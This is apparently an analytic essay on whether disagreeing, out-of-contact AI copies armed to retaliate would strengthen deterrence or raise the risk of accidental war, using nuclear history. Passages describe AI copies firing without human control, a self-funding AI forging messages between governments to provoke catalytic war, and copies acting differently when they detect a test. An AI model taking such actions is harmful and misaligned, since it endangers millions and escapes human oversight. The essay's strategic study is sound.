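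A more serious simplification is the model's assumption that retaliation by one copy is as bad as retaliation by all ten. This may be roughly true for nuclear weapons, since a single strike could start a general war. It is less plausible for cyberattacks, where one copy might do a tenth of the damage that ten could. If damage were proportional to the number of copies that retaliate, the adversary would face the same expected damage whether or not the copies agreed. Disagreement would then add little or nothing to deterrence in the moderate cases where it otherwise looks most useful.

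## The view that disagreement strengthens deterrence

Nobody seems to have defended this view in print for AI copies, so the case for it has to be reconstructed from Schelling's argument and Cold War practice. The nearest published remark about AI is in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, where Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect that some states may automate nuclear launch, or threaten to, because they believe it would give them a coercive advantage. They don't recommend doing so. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they doubt that their own forces could retaliate after an attack. Disagreement would help these states most, since independent copies make a small chance of retaliation larger.

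Four arguments support the view, and only some of them depend on the copies disagreeing.

### The owner's prudence no longer protects the adversary

An adversary who commits a violation is betting that the owner will not choose mutual ruin. This is a poor bet when the copies are separated, because the owner may want restraint but be unable to order it. Each copy only has to decide whether an attack has happened.

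One machine that mechanically followed its orders would deter an attack as well as many copies would. Disagreement starts to matter if the copies can also be prudent, since one might refuse to retaliate because retaliation cannot undo the attack and will kill millions of people. Suppose the adversary thinks each copy has a 90% chance of refusing. He can be fairly confident that a single copy will refuse, but if ten copies decide independently and any one of them can retaliate, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35%.

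The argument's weak point is its assumption that the copies are independent. Schelling's officials disagree partly because they hold different values, whereas copies start with the same ones. Ten copies could interpret their sensor data differently and still all conclude that retaliation is pointless. The adversary's bet that they won't retaliate would then be nearly as good as it was against one copy.

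### Killing the leadership settles nothing

An attacker may hope to escape retaliation by killing the owner's leaders or cutting them off. If the copies disagree, he has to predict how each surviving copy will interpret its leaders' silence, and he has removed the only people who could call the copies off. Disagreeing copies are harder to plan for than a fixed procedure such as the Soviet Perimeter system, because an attacker who learned the procedure would have only one set of conditions to work around.

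Britain and the United States both made arrangements of this kind with people in place of copies.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol at all times. Only the prime minister, or a deputy the prime minister has named, can order it to fire. Each new prime minister also writes a letter to every submarine's commander, with instructions in case nobody is left to give orders.

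Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral and former senior nuclear official at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that the letters are meant to deter a single devastating strike. Such a strike could kill the prime minister and the deputies and damage the communications network enough to put a firing order in doubt. Because of the letters, an enemy cannot rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation, whatever the prime minister actually wrote.

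The commander must first judge whether the British state still exists. He can listen to broadcasts, but he cannot call home without giving away his position. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), by the physicist James Acton, quotes the historian Peter Hennessy as saying that one of the last tests is whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme has been silent for several days. The Independent quotes him as saying the exact number of days is highly secret.

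The commander opens the letter only then. A former planner told Hennessy that the prime minister has four options: telling the commander to join the Americans, sail to Australia, retaliate or use his own judgement. Acton says he has heard senior naval figures suggest that a commander might use his own judgement even if ordered to retaliate.

A foreign government therefore has to guess both the prime minister's choice and the commander's. The outline of the system has been public since at least 2008, when the British government formally disclosed it, and Hennessy had described the radio test before that. Old letters give no evidence of what prime ministers usually write. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence repeated that it does not keep letters once new ones have replaced them (tompashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

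The main safeguard is time. Gower describes the checks before the letter is opened as complex and exhaustive, with many stages. In peacetime the missiles have no targets set and would need several days' notice to fire. But the submarines lack permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. Gower attributes their absence to the last-resort policy.

The letters show that a nuclear power has relied on the uncertain choice of a delegate who is out of contact, and has let its enemies know this. They are weaker evidence about disagreement, because normally only one submarine is on patrol and only one commander has to judge. He can also wait for days because his submarine is hard to find, whereas a copy at a fixed site might expect an attacker to destroy it much sooner.

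### American commanders out of contact

In late 1959, President Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed several top commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him. One purpose was to ensure a rapid response if a Soviet attack on Washington killed the president, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

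The orders also covered major attacks on American forces abroad. Burr (2001) notes that they mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks in these cases. If Soviet-bloc armies had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Burr considers this consistent with Eisenhower's idea of deterrence, which relied on Soviet leaders not choosing to destroy themselves.

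The American government told the Soviet Union almost nothing about its delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons. The exception was air defence, for which Eisenhower had delegated authority earlier. General Earle Partridge, who commanded air defence, told a magazine in 1957 that he could use nuclear weapons against hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody", and the New York Times reported this a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its rules against public comment, as the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) recounts.

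The wider orders came to light only in the early 1980s. It is unclear whether Soviet leaders suspected them earlier, and orders they knew nothing about could not have deterred them. The orders were kept secret partly because John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would learn of them and restrict the use of American weapons, or even try to expel American forces.

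The safeguards were mostly limits on who could act and when. The orders to the Strategic Air Command, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, gave commanders authority only until they could reach the president or his successor. Commanders had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation". Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, they had to confirm through approved procedures that it had happened. Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, crews of manned forces were also to be warned that they might be recalled on the way to their targets. Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass the authority further down without his specific approval, according to a record released through the National Security Archive.

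Another safeguard fits poorly with the view that disagreement helps. Burr reports that Eisenhower wanted his deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the orders. Eisenhower wanted several people to each be able to act without him, but he also wanted them to agree on when they should.

His successors knew that this might not be enough. McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President Kennedy, warned in January 1961 that a commander who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the orders in place. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had concluded by January 1963 that such delegation was not in the American interest, but in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version. These men apparently thought that having nobody able to respond was worse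 than risking a commander's mistake. That supports the argument about killing the leadership, but does not suggest that any of them saw disagreement among commanders as an advantage.

### Acting just beneath the trigger

If the trigger for retaliation is clear, the adversary knows how much he can get away with. Suppose hostile acts could be rated from 0 for harmless to 100 for an all-out attack, and everyone knew that the copies would retaliate at 60. The adversary could then safely and repeatedly do anything rated below 60. Schelling worried about aggression in moderate steps, each too small to be worth a war. His remedy was a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily risk of war rising as the enemy moves from one wire to the next.

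Disagreeing copies might provide such a series without anyone designing it. Suppose instead that each copy's trigger is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 90, independently of the others. The average trigger is still 60, but the lowest of ten averages about 35.

| Severity of the act | Known trigger at 60 | One copy, trigger unknown | Ten copies, triggers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | no risk | 5% | 40% |
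| 40 | no risk | 17% | 84% |
| 59 | no risk | 48% | 99.9% |

It also takes less risk to deter a small encroachment. If the prize is a tenth as valuable, X rises from 99 to 990, and the added risk needed to stop him falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

But the owner shares that risk. Its most suspicious copy could start a war over an act rated 33 that the owner considers only a nuisance. Eisenhower's government avoided this problem. Burr explains that its instructions described major attack scenarios so that commanders would not answer minor encounters with nuclear weapons.

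The argument has little historical support. Schelling suggested that fear of a larger war may have helped deter China and the Soviet Union from going further against Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists. But he said only that one could argue this, and other explanations, such as fear of losing a local fight, would also fit the facts.

### A threat that survives a test

An owner that swears to retaliate and then does nothing shows that it was bluffing. A threat that creates only a risk of retaliation is harder to expose as a bluff. Schelling compares an aggressor who gets away with a violation to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and would be foolish to conclude that the game is safe.

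How foolish this is depends on the size of the risk. Suppose the adversary starts out thinking it equally likely that the copies are armed and that the story is a bluff. The table shows how likely he should still consider it that they are armed after violations go unpunished, calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It uses the earlier illustrative chances of retaliation for one copy and for ten independent copies.

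| Threat, if it is genuine | After 1 violation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain retaliation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten copies, R = 40% | 37% | 7% | 0.6% |
| One copy, R = 5% | 49% | 44% | 37% |

Schelling's point holds well when the chance of retaliation is 5%. It holds much less well for ten independent copies, because with a 40% chance, retaliation should soon occur. An owner who relies on disagreement to raise R makes the threat less able to survive tests.

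The comparison with roulette also assumes that the player spins the cylinder before every round, so that each round carries a new risk. Repeating an act carries no new risk if each copy has a fixed trigger and always rates the same kind of act the same way. If an act rated 40 goes unpunished, then no copy has a trigger of 40 or below, and the adversary can repeat the act safely. Some of the danger would return if the copies' answers varied randomly, if each site provided new evidence, or if a log of past incidents made a copy more suspicious after each one. Lasting differences in what the copies count as an attack are enough to make an adversary's first small step dangerous, but not a repetition of that step.

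### "I will" and "I may"

Schelling's rule is that a threatener should say "I will", not "I may", so an owner who announces that its copies might retaliate seems to break it. He makes an exception for threats that are partly outside the threatener's control, but the exception does not apply if the adversary is uncertain only about what the threatener wants.

Separated copies make a threat that leaves something to chance as long as the owner cannot reach them. If the adversary suspects the owner has kept a secret recall code, he must again guess whether the owner would use it rather than be destroyed, and he may well press on.

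The British letters are only partly a threat that leaves something to chance. Doubt about what a prime minister wrote is doubt about that person's motives, so an enemy convinced that no prime minister would order pointless revenge could discount the letter. A dead prime minister cannot control the commander's judgement, which is a separate source of doubt.

An owner could remove the uncertainty by ordering every copy to retaliate without fail, but this would commit it to certain war if the threat failed to deter. Schelling points out that a risk of one in twenty leaves nineteen-to-one odds of escaping war. This argument favors a low R, however. With ten independent copies and an R of 40%, the odds of escape are only three to two.

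### How to obey when the triggers are unknown

The adversary also has to know how to comply, which is hard if any naval exercise or satellite test might set off a copy.

The adversary does not need to know every trigger, though. A person on Schelling's slope cannot tell exactly where he will slip, but he knows which way leads away from the chasm. In the example above, every act rated below 30 is safe. The owner could publish a list of these acts and leave the adversary unsure only about more serious ones. Eisenhower's instructions had roughly this form, since they excluded minor incidents but left commanders to judge what counted as a "major assault". But the instructions were secret, so Soviet leaders could not use them as a guide.

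Good behaviour does not protect a country from retaliation aimed at it by mistake or for another country's attack. Until October 1968, American orders for use if the president was dead or missing called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, according to a meeting record published by the National Security Archive. China could have kept the peace and still been destroyed for a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive reports that Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the arrangement "dangerous" and that Johnson approved changes the next day.

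A published list of safe acts would work only if every copy respected it. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of having drifted enough to retaliate for something on the list, the chance that at least one has is almost 10%. If the adversary's ordinary activities include that act, F is also almost 10%, far above the 1% that an owner with Y at 99 can accept. The copies therefore have to agree almost perfectly about which acts are harmless, even if they differ about which serious acts call for retaliation.

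## The view that it mainly makes accidental war more likely

Even if the copies agreed perfectly about which acts are harmless, one of them could start a war by wrongly concluding that a serious attack had taken place. On the second view, disagreement mostly adds to this danger, and the danger does little to restrain the adversary. Nobody seems to have made this case in print for AI copies either. Some of the best evidence for it comes from naval officers who had a nuclear weapon and could not reach their superiors.

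### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American aircraft and destroyers caught up with one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal a submarine to surface. Vadim Orlov, who led the team on board that intercepted radio signals, says in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. The air was above 45°C and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had failed to contact Moscow. According to Orlov, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started. He then consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

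Other accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing. According to a 2022 National Security Archive review, Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, mistook the low-flying aircraft for an attack, and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo crew. Neither Ketov nor Orlov was there to see this.

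Arkhipov was there but said little about it. In a 1997 speech, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that searchlights had left the captain too dazzled to give orders and that aircraft had fired more than 300 shells around the submarine. He did not describe his own role or say that anyone had called for the nuclear torpedo. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, rejects a similar story about machine-gun fire because the planes it named carried no machine guns.

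In the best-known version, a launch needed the consent of all three officers, and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) repeats this version but warns that the details are controversial. Orlov mentions no vote. The rules for using the torpedo are also in dispute. Drent reports a Russian account in which only the defence minister could authorise its use. The National Security Archive (2012) says that the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull.

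We can be fairly confident that B-59's captain, who was out of contact, thought war might have begun, and that Arkhipov helped to calm him. Nobody can say with confidence that a launch was minutes away. But Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that poor communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

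The American forces did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, so the danger of a nuclear launch, though real, did not deter them. President Kennedy worried that the explosive signals might cause a misunderstanding, but his navy went on using them. It might have kept its distance if it had known what B-59 was carrying.

Disagreement among the officers probably made B-59 safer, because they could talk to each other and the captain, Savitsky, listened. Separated AI copies cannot talk through their disagreements. If Savitsky and Arkhipov had each been alone on a submarine, Arkhipov's calm would not have restrained Savitsky.

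### Silence without an attack

B-59 was out of contact because of the Soviet navy's own schedule and equipment, made worse by the American pursuit, and not because Moscow had been attacked. Drent explains that Moscow sent messages to its submarines at midnight Moscow time, which was four in the afternoon near Cuba. To receive them, a captain had to come up and raise an antenna in daylight while American planes were searching for him. The crew of at least one submarine asked for a different time, without success. After B-36 surfaced, it needed 48 attempts to get a single report through to Moscow.

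Separated copies could also lose contact by accident. The adversary is deterred only by the risk that a violation would add, and he cannot prevent these blackouts by complying, so the danger they create gives him no reason to comply.

A sensible copy would take this into account. Suppose faults break the link once a month, and the chance of an attack that breaks it is one in a thousand each year. Then an attack causes only about one blackout in 12,000, so silence alone is very weak evidence of war. An owner could include this in the copies' instructions. But the copy most ready to fire decides for all of them, and it may be the one that gives silence too much weight.

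Ambiguous events are harder to deal with than silence. Arkhipov said the submarines' written instructions allowed a captain to use conventional weapons if he came under armed attack. His decision to fire therefore depended on whether he thought shooting near the submarine was an attack on it. The copy at site 9, which knows that someone has jammed its link, similarly has to judge whether the jamming is an attack.

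### A promise the owner cannot make

Schelling says little in his book about assuring an adversary that he will be safe if he complies, but he took this up in an essay on accidental war for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960. Schelling (1960) argues that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm is dangerous because it may convince a frightened leader that war is coming anyway and that waiting will make it worse. Deterrence therefore has to make holding back look safe as well as make attacking look dangerous. Schelling saw that these aims can conflict, because much of what makes attacking look dangerous to an enemy also makes holding back look dangerous.

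He wanted governments to reduce the risk of accidents turning into war, and to avoid forces that would "go off like a match in a fireworks factory". He recommended spending more on communications and command procedures, and building forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to respond in a hurry. If an accident did happen, each government should be able to tell the other that it understood what had happened was an accident and was not about to retaliate.

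This is consistent with his case for threats whose danger falls when the adversary backs down, because the essay is largely about false alarms, equipment failures and other people's mischief, which may happen however carefully the adversary behaves.

An owner with separated copies could give only part of the reassurance that Schelling had in mind. It could truthfully promise that its army and navy would not respond to an accident, but it could not promise the same for its copies. Even an adversary who believed the owner would have to worry about the copies, and his fear might tempt him to strike first.

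He would also have trouble reassuring the copies. In 1962, Washington told the Soviet government in advance that its explosive signals were harmless. The Soviet captains later said the message never reached them, according to the National Security Archive. Drent says that B-59 did receive it, and that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied anyway. In both accounts, telling Moscow was not enough to reassure Savitsky.

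One part of Schelling's essay does support the case for dispersed copies. He points out that a system with more accidents is not always more likely to start a war. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, but the airborne bombers would survive a surprise attack, so their government could safely wait and check. Ten well-hidden copies could also safely wait, perhaps for days, as the British submarine commander does. But the commander can listen to the radio while he waits, whereas a copy that has lost its link and has only one seismometer may learn nothing more.

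### A small risk repeated for years

The ten independent copies in the earlier example have a 1.0% chance of firing falsely in each blackout. The table shows how this risk builds up with one blackout a month, if the chance stays the same and the blackouts are independent.

| Time armed | One copy | Ten independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| One year | 1.2% | 11% |
| Five years | 5.8% | 45% |
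| Ten years | 11% | 70% |

Ten copies carry as much risk in one year as a single copy does in ten. If the owner's ceiling for F is 1%, as it is when Y is 99, ten copies nearly reach it in the first month. To stay below 1% for ten years, each copy would have to fire by mistake in fewer than about one in 120,000 blackouts.

The owner might answer that the benefit builds up too, because ten years of obedience are worth more than one month. But if war were only 99 times as bad as a month of obedience is good, ten years of obedience (120 months) would be worth more than avoiding the war. Few people would accept that if the war were nuclear, though it is easier to accept if retaliation means a cyberattack that closes some ports.

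A better answer is that the risk need not stay constant. When the link comes back, the owner can read each copy's log, find the one that nearly fired, and correct or replace it. The owner could also arm the copies only during a crisis, and two weeks at the table's monthly rate would carry a risk of about 0.5%. Risk therefore builds up most in copies that stay armed for years with little inspection, although an owner hiding its copies from attack may prefer to visit them rarely.

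### When the crisis is over and a copy has not heard

Schelling's essay describes two countries on high alert that both want to stand down, but neither wants to go first because the other could then attack. While they stay on alert, false alarms are more likely and look more serious. Schelling wanted the two sides to be able to agree quickly on a schedule for standing down together. Separated copies could not take part. If the adversary withdrew and the owner accepted, the copies would keep interpreting events as if the crisis had not ended.

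Something like this happened in 1962. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba on 28 October. Two days later, the American destroyer *Blandy* found another of the four submarines, B-130, and kept it underwater for more than 14 hours. The destroyer's sonar operators mistook the submarine's decoys for torpedoes, and their captain prepared to attack. As the submarine surfaced, an American sailor pointed a gun at it and the Soviet captain prepared to fire his own torpedoes. Drent takes these details from a book by Peter Huchthausen, who was serving on the *Blandy*, but warns that parts of the book are far-fetched. If these details are accurate, the two crews came close to fighting after their governments had agreed on how to end the crisis.

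The crews could be dangerous without knowing how serious the crisis was. Arkhipov said that the submariners learned only after they got home that the world had been on the verge of war. One admiral told them that nobody had expected them to come back alive.

A copy could also restart a war that had stopped. Schelling wanted governments to keep control of their forces for hours or days after fighting began, so that they could limit the war and accept a surrender. But if an owner agreed to a ceasefire on the second day, a copy that was still deciding whether to fire might do so on the third. The owner could prevent this by making each copy's authority to fire expire after, say, 24 hours without contact. An adversary who learned of the time limit, however, could cut the link and wait for that authority to expire.

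### Deceiving one copy

A third party could also try to make a copy fire. Nuclear strategists call a war between two nuclear-armed states a catalytic war if a third party, usually a smaller state or a terrorist group, deliberately provokes it. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, suggests that the third party could be an AI system that pays for its own computing and keeps running without human help. Such a system might forge messages between governments during a crisis, or provoke a crisis to distract two states that were trying to regulate it. Panda says this possibility deserves study but does not estimate how likely it is.

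His examples involve deceiving people, and he treats them as a separate problem from faulty automated retaliation. Someone could use the same kind of deception on separated copies. If the forged evidence were as convincing as a real violation, the chance of a launch would equal R, which in the earlier example is 5% for ten copies that always agree and 40% for ten that judge independently. Disagreement makes the copies both a stronger threat and easier to exploit, because convincing any one of them is enough to cause a launch.

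An innocent adversary could not easily protect himself. He might convince the owner that the evidence was forged, but neither of them could inform the copies.

Governments may see this danger and refuse to build such a system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. One reason it gives is that the AI would have to resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate its inputs, which has proved very difficult. It also argues that political leaders would never give up so important a decision. These are good reasons to doubt that nuclear-armed states will install copies like the ten in the example. They apply less well to a state that wants to retaliate with cyberattacks, and the point about political leaders does not apply to an AI system that is itself the owner.

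### When the adversary does control the risk

The main reply is that the danger of accidental war rises in a crisis, which the adversary can often choose not to start. B-59 gives this reply some support. Savitsky called for the torpedo after American forces had surrounded his submarine and set off explosions near its hull, or, in Ketov's version, after their planes had flown low over it. The poor radio link alone had not been enough to make him do so. The Americans could have lowered the risk by pulling back, but they did not know about the torpedo, so it gave them no reason to.

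For AI copies, the reply holds if attacks are the main cause of separation. Suppose the owner builds links so reliable that a fault breaks them only once in ten years. An adversary who leaves the links alone then faces a false-fire chance of about 0.1% a year from the ten copies, compared with 11% when faults are monthly. If he cuts the links, he immediately faces a 1.0% chance, as much as he would otherwise face in ten years, so he can avoid most of the danger by leaving them alone. When faults are monthly, cutting the links adds only one blackout to the twelve he would face that year anyway.

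Better links have a drawback, because they give the copies reason to take a blackout more seriously. If there is still one chance in a thousand each year of an attack that breaks the links, about one blackout in a hundred now comes from an attack, compared with one in 12,000 before. But even if their greater alarm raised the chance of a false fire to 10% per blackout, the yearly risk from faults would be only about 1%.

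The owner would also have to keep the links working in a crisis, when they are most likely to fail. Drent notes that in October 1962 a surge of messages overloaded the American navy's radio network and crucial messages did not reach ships at sea. If a surge like that cut off the copies during a crisis that the owner or a third country had started, the adversary would be in danger through no fault of his own.

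## The view that the owner cannot put the risk to use

On the third view, disagreement among separated copies may create a serious risk of war, but the owner cannot raise that risk to win a concession, lower it afterwards, or safely show the adversary how large it is. No published work seems to make this case about AI copies, but several political scientists have raised similar doubts about human leaders and commanders.

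### Raising and lowering the risk

Schelling wrote that a government cannot raise the risk of war just by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping events under control, such as sending more troops or introducing a new weapon. Ideally, only the enemy's withdrawal can then calm the situation.

According to Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists who re-examined Schelling's theory in *International Security* in 2023, the purest real example he could think of was a fighter plane "buzzing" another aircraft. The pilot can adjust the risk by flying closer or flying away. Disagreement among copies gives the owner no such control. If two copies interpret jamming differently on Monday, they will probably still do so on Friday, regardless of what the owner has demanded or the adversary has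 conceded.

Schelling also imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day until the enemy meets the owner's demands, and nobody can stop it before then. Each spin has a known chance of starting a total war. Nobody can stop separated copies either, but the box has to switch off once the enemy complies. A copy without a communications link may never learn that the enemy has complied. If it heard on the radio that the enemy had withdrawn, it would have to judge whether the news was genuine.

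In 1757 a French general, Louis-Joseph de Montcalm, tried to use a danger of this kind while besieging the British at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State. He warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire, he might not have the time or power to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. The allies had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, and they felt cheated of it under the terms. Some of them attacked the departing column and caused dozens of casualties. Pauly and McDermott tell the story as an example of lost control. Montcalm's warning was accurate, but it did not bring a quick surrender, and the danger did not end when the British complied. This is only one case, and the warning may have contributed to the eventual surrender.

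This objection is strongest when the owner wants the adversary to undo something the adversary has already done. To deter a violation, the owner does not have to raise the risk himself, as long as the violation raises it. But the adversary cannot lower the risk again by withdrawing, so the threat gives him little reason to stop halfway.

### Showing the adversary that the copies disagree

An owner gains if the adversary believes the owner's AI copies are unpredictable, whether or not they are. The adversary knows this, so he has reason to doubt whatever the owner tells him about the copies.

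President Nixon had this problem in 1969, when he wanted North Vietnam and the Soviet Union to think he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. He told his adviser Henry Kissinger to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that Nixon was "out of control". He also sent eighteen bombers with thermonuclear weapons toward Soviet airspace, where they turned and circled. A North Vietnamese diplomat later said that his government had not believed in Nixon's "big stick", because American troops were steadily leaving. Yet two of the bombers came so close to each other that a classified report called the operation unsafe. On Pauly and McDermott's account, Nixon ran a real risk of an accident and gained nothing.

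Leaders also tend to overestimate how united their enemies are. Pauly and McDermott take this point from the political scientist Robert Jervis and note that many American officials treated the Soviet Union as a monolith while knowing how divided their own government was. An adversary might be even more likely to make this mistake about ten AI copies with identical weights.

However, the owner may not have to announce the risk. Schelling thought that such risks often "go without saying", since no government wants to advertise that it is prone to disastrous mistakes. An adversary who builds similar AI systems could test how far copies of his own diverge and estimate the risk from the results.

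If the opponent remains unconvinced, the owner could offer proof, but the proof may help the opponent defeat the threat. Schelling noted this dilemma in a footnote to chapter 7. A country that demonstrates a secret weapon may help its enemy prepare a defence against it. Likewise, stationing troops in a disputed area proves that a country will fight there, but also shows the enemy where the troops are.

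The copies' triggers illustrate this. In the earlier example, each of ten triggers lay somewhere between 30 and 90 on a scale of severity. An adversary who knew only this would put the risk of an act rated 37 at about 71%. If the owner published the real triggers and the lowest was 38, the adversary would know that the act was safe. Giving him the weights would be worse, because he could run the system privately as often as he liked to find attacks it would miss or forged evidence that would make it fire.

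Partial proof might be safer. In the same chapter, Schelling suggests that arms inspectors could check a sample of the enemy's forces, which might reveal cheating without revealing enough to help a surprise attack. The owner could similarly let the adversary draw scenarios at random from an agreed pool, run the copies on them in a sealed room, and report only how often at least one copy retaliated. If that happened in 24 out of 60 scenarios with a violation, the adversary could be fairly confident that R was between 29% and 53%. A low F is harder to prove. To be fairly confident that it was below 1%, the adversary would need to see no false fires in about 300 scenarios without a violation.

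Even then, the owner would have learned only how the copies behave in tests. They might judge differently if they could tell that a scenario was not real, and he could replace them afterwards.

The owner could prove the risk to the adversary more easily with a lottery. Schelling describes a random device whose odds the other player knows, though not its result. The owner could build one into each site and let the adversary inspect the design. But then it would not need its copies to disagree, because it could use copies that judged reliably and retaliated with a probability it chose. Disagreement is a poorer source of chance because the owner neither chooses nor knows the odds.

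### Whether chance removes the choice

Schelling solved the problem of credibility by taking the final decision partly out of the threatener's hands. Pauly and McDermott reply that chance seldom removes choice, because somebody still has to decide what to do after the chance event. They describe three ways in which risk arises in a nuclear crisis:

- In an accident, two planes may collide or a warning shot may hit someone. Leaders must still decide how to respond, even if a nuclear weapon has gone off.
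- When leaders lose self-control, they still have a choice, but anger, panic or a mistaken belief about the enemy leads them to make it badly.
- When leaders lose control of others, someone else makes the choice, such as a commander who has advance authority to fire. This group also includes limited war, in which the next decision may belong to the enemy.

Pauly and McDermott conclude that a threat can be credible even if a leader keeps full control of the weapons, because nobody can be sure what a frightened or angry person will do.

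Separated copies belong in the last group, where the authors agree that the leader no longer has a choice. The authors also make an exception for a doomsday machine that is already running. But somebody chose to give the copies the power to act alone, and the adversary can direct threats at that choice. He might announce that he will treat any strike by a copy as the owner's deliberate act. The owner would then have a strong reason to disarm the copies before a crisis, and the adversary might never have to face them.

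Leaders can also make choices after a copy has fired. Suppose the adversary fears general war more than a single strike. He might answer only half of the strikes he had provoked, but answer every strike that came without a violation because he would think it was unprovoked. With ten independent copies, the chance of general war would be about 20% after a violation and still 1.0% otherwise. His choices would halve the threat without reducing the danger from false fires.

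*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) is a roundtable in which several scholars discussed the article with its authors. Marika Landau-Wells pointed out that coercion depends on whether the target believes the weapons might be used. She added that if a mechanical fault could cause a launch with or without the threat, that risk is irrelevant to coercion. By the same reasoning, only the added risk, roughly R − F, deters.

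Joshua Rovner was more doubtful, arguing in the roundtable that handing decisions to subordinates has not clearly given leaders any leverage. To him, Pauly and McDermott's own examples suggested that uncontrolled violence mostly enrages its victims and makes them less willing to give way. He also thought that leaving something to chance shows a lack of resolve, because a resolute leader would make a clear threat. He suggested that such threats may matter very little, neither winning concessions nor causing escalation. Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle that psychology may limit what such threats can achieve, but thought the net effect was still unclear.

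Rovner's best evidence is that successful threats that leave something to chance are hard to find. This counts against such threats, but not heavily, because an adversary who decides not to attack may leave no record of why. The American government also kept Eisenhower's wider delegation of nuclear authority secret, so it was not a fair test of whether such threats work.

A different objection to Pauly and McDermott is that they overstate the role of human choice. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (2023), argues that the control leaders seem to have over deterrence is partly an illusion. She cites the hydrogen bombs that fell by accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and "probably should have detonated". She also cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 did not report a false warning of five American missiles as a real attack. She thinks another officer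 on the same shift would probably have reported it as one. If luck has mattered this much, governments have not known how large a risk they were running. An owner who also did not know the size of the risk could not aim for the narrow range in which Schelling's threat is worth making.

### The danger that exists already

McGeorge Bundy, the Kennedy aide who had worried about commanders starting a war on their own, argued in the 1980s that large nuclear arsenals deter just by existing, an effect he called existential deterrence. No leader can be sure that a nuclear war would stay small, so each has reason to be careful whatever the other side has announced or planned. If he was right, an owner with nuclear weapons may already have all the uncertainty it needs for deterrence.

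Suppose an invasion already carries a 3% chance of nuclear war from any cause, and holding back carries almost none. With X at 99, a 1% risk is enough to deter the adversary, so he would hold back even without the copies. Ten independent copies would raise the risk after an invasion to about 42%, but the owner would gain no deterrence in return for accepting a 1.0% chance of a false fire in every blackout.

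The war in Ukraine gives Bundy's argument some support. Janice Gross Stein notes in the roundtable that President Biden had decided before Russia's invasion that American forces would not fight there, because direct combat could lead to a third world war. When she wrote in 2023, Russia had made only verbal threats. It had not put its strategic nuclear forces on alert or given up any control over them. She concludes that no explicit threat was necessary, let alone one that left something to chance.

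Weiner counts the same war as a failure of deterrence, because NATO countries sent Ukraine increasingly advanced weapons despite Russia's threats. Both accounts can be true, since fear of nuclear war may have kept out American troops but not American weapons. In principle, copies with low triggers could help deter these smaller steps, but the owner would then risk nuclear war over an arms shipment.

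Bundy's argument also depends on weapons surviving the first attack. In the late 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the nuclear balance "precarious" in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* and argued that deterrence in the 1960s would take sustained effort. An owner who shared his worry might well want copies at ten sites. But ten copies that agree are as hard to destroy as ten that disagree, so the need to survive an attack is not a reason to want them to disagree.

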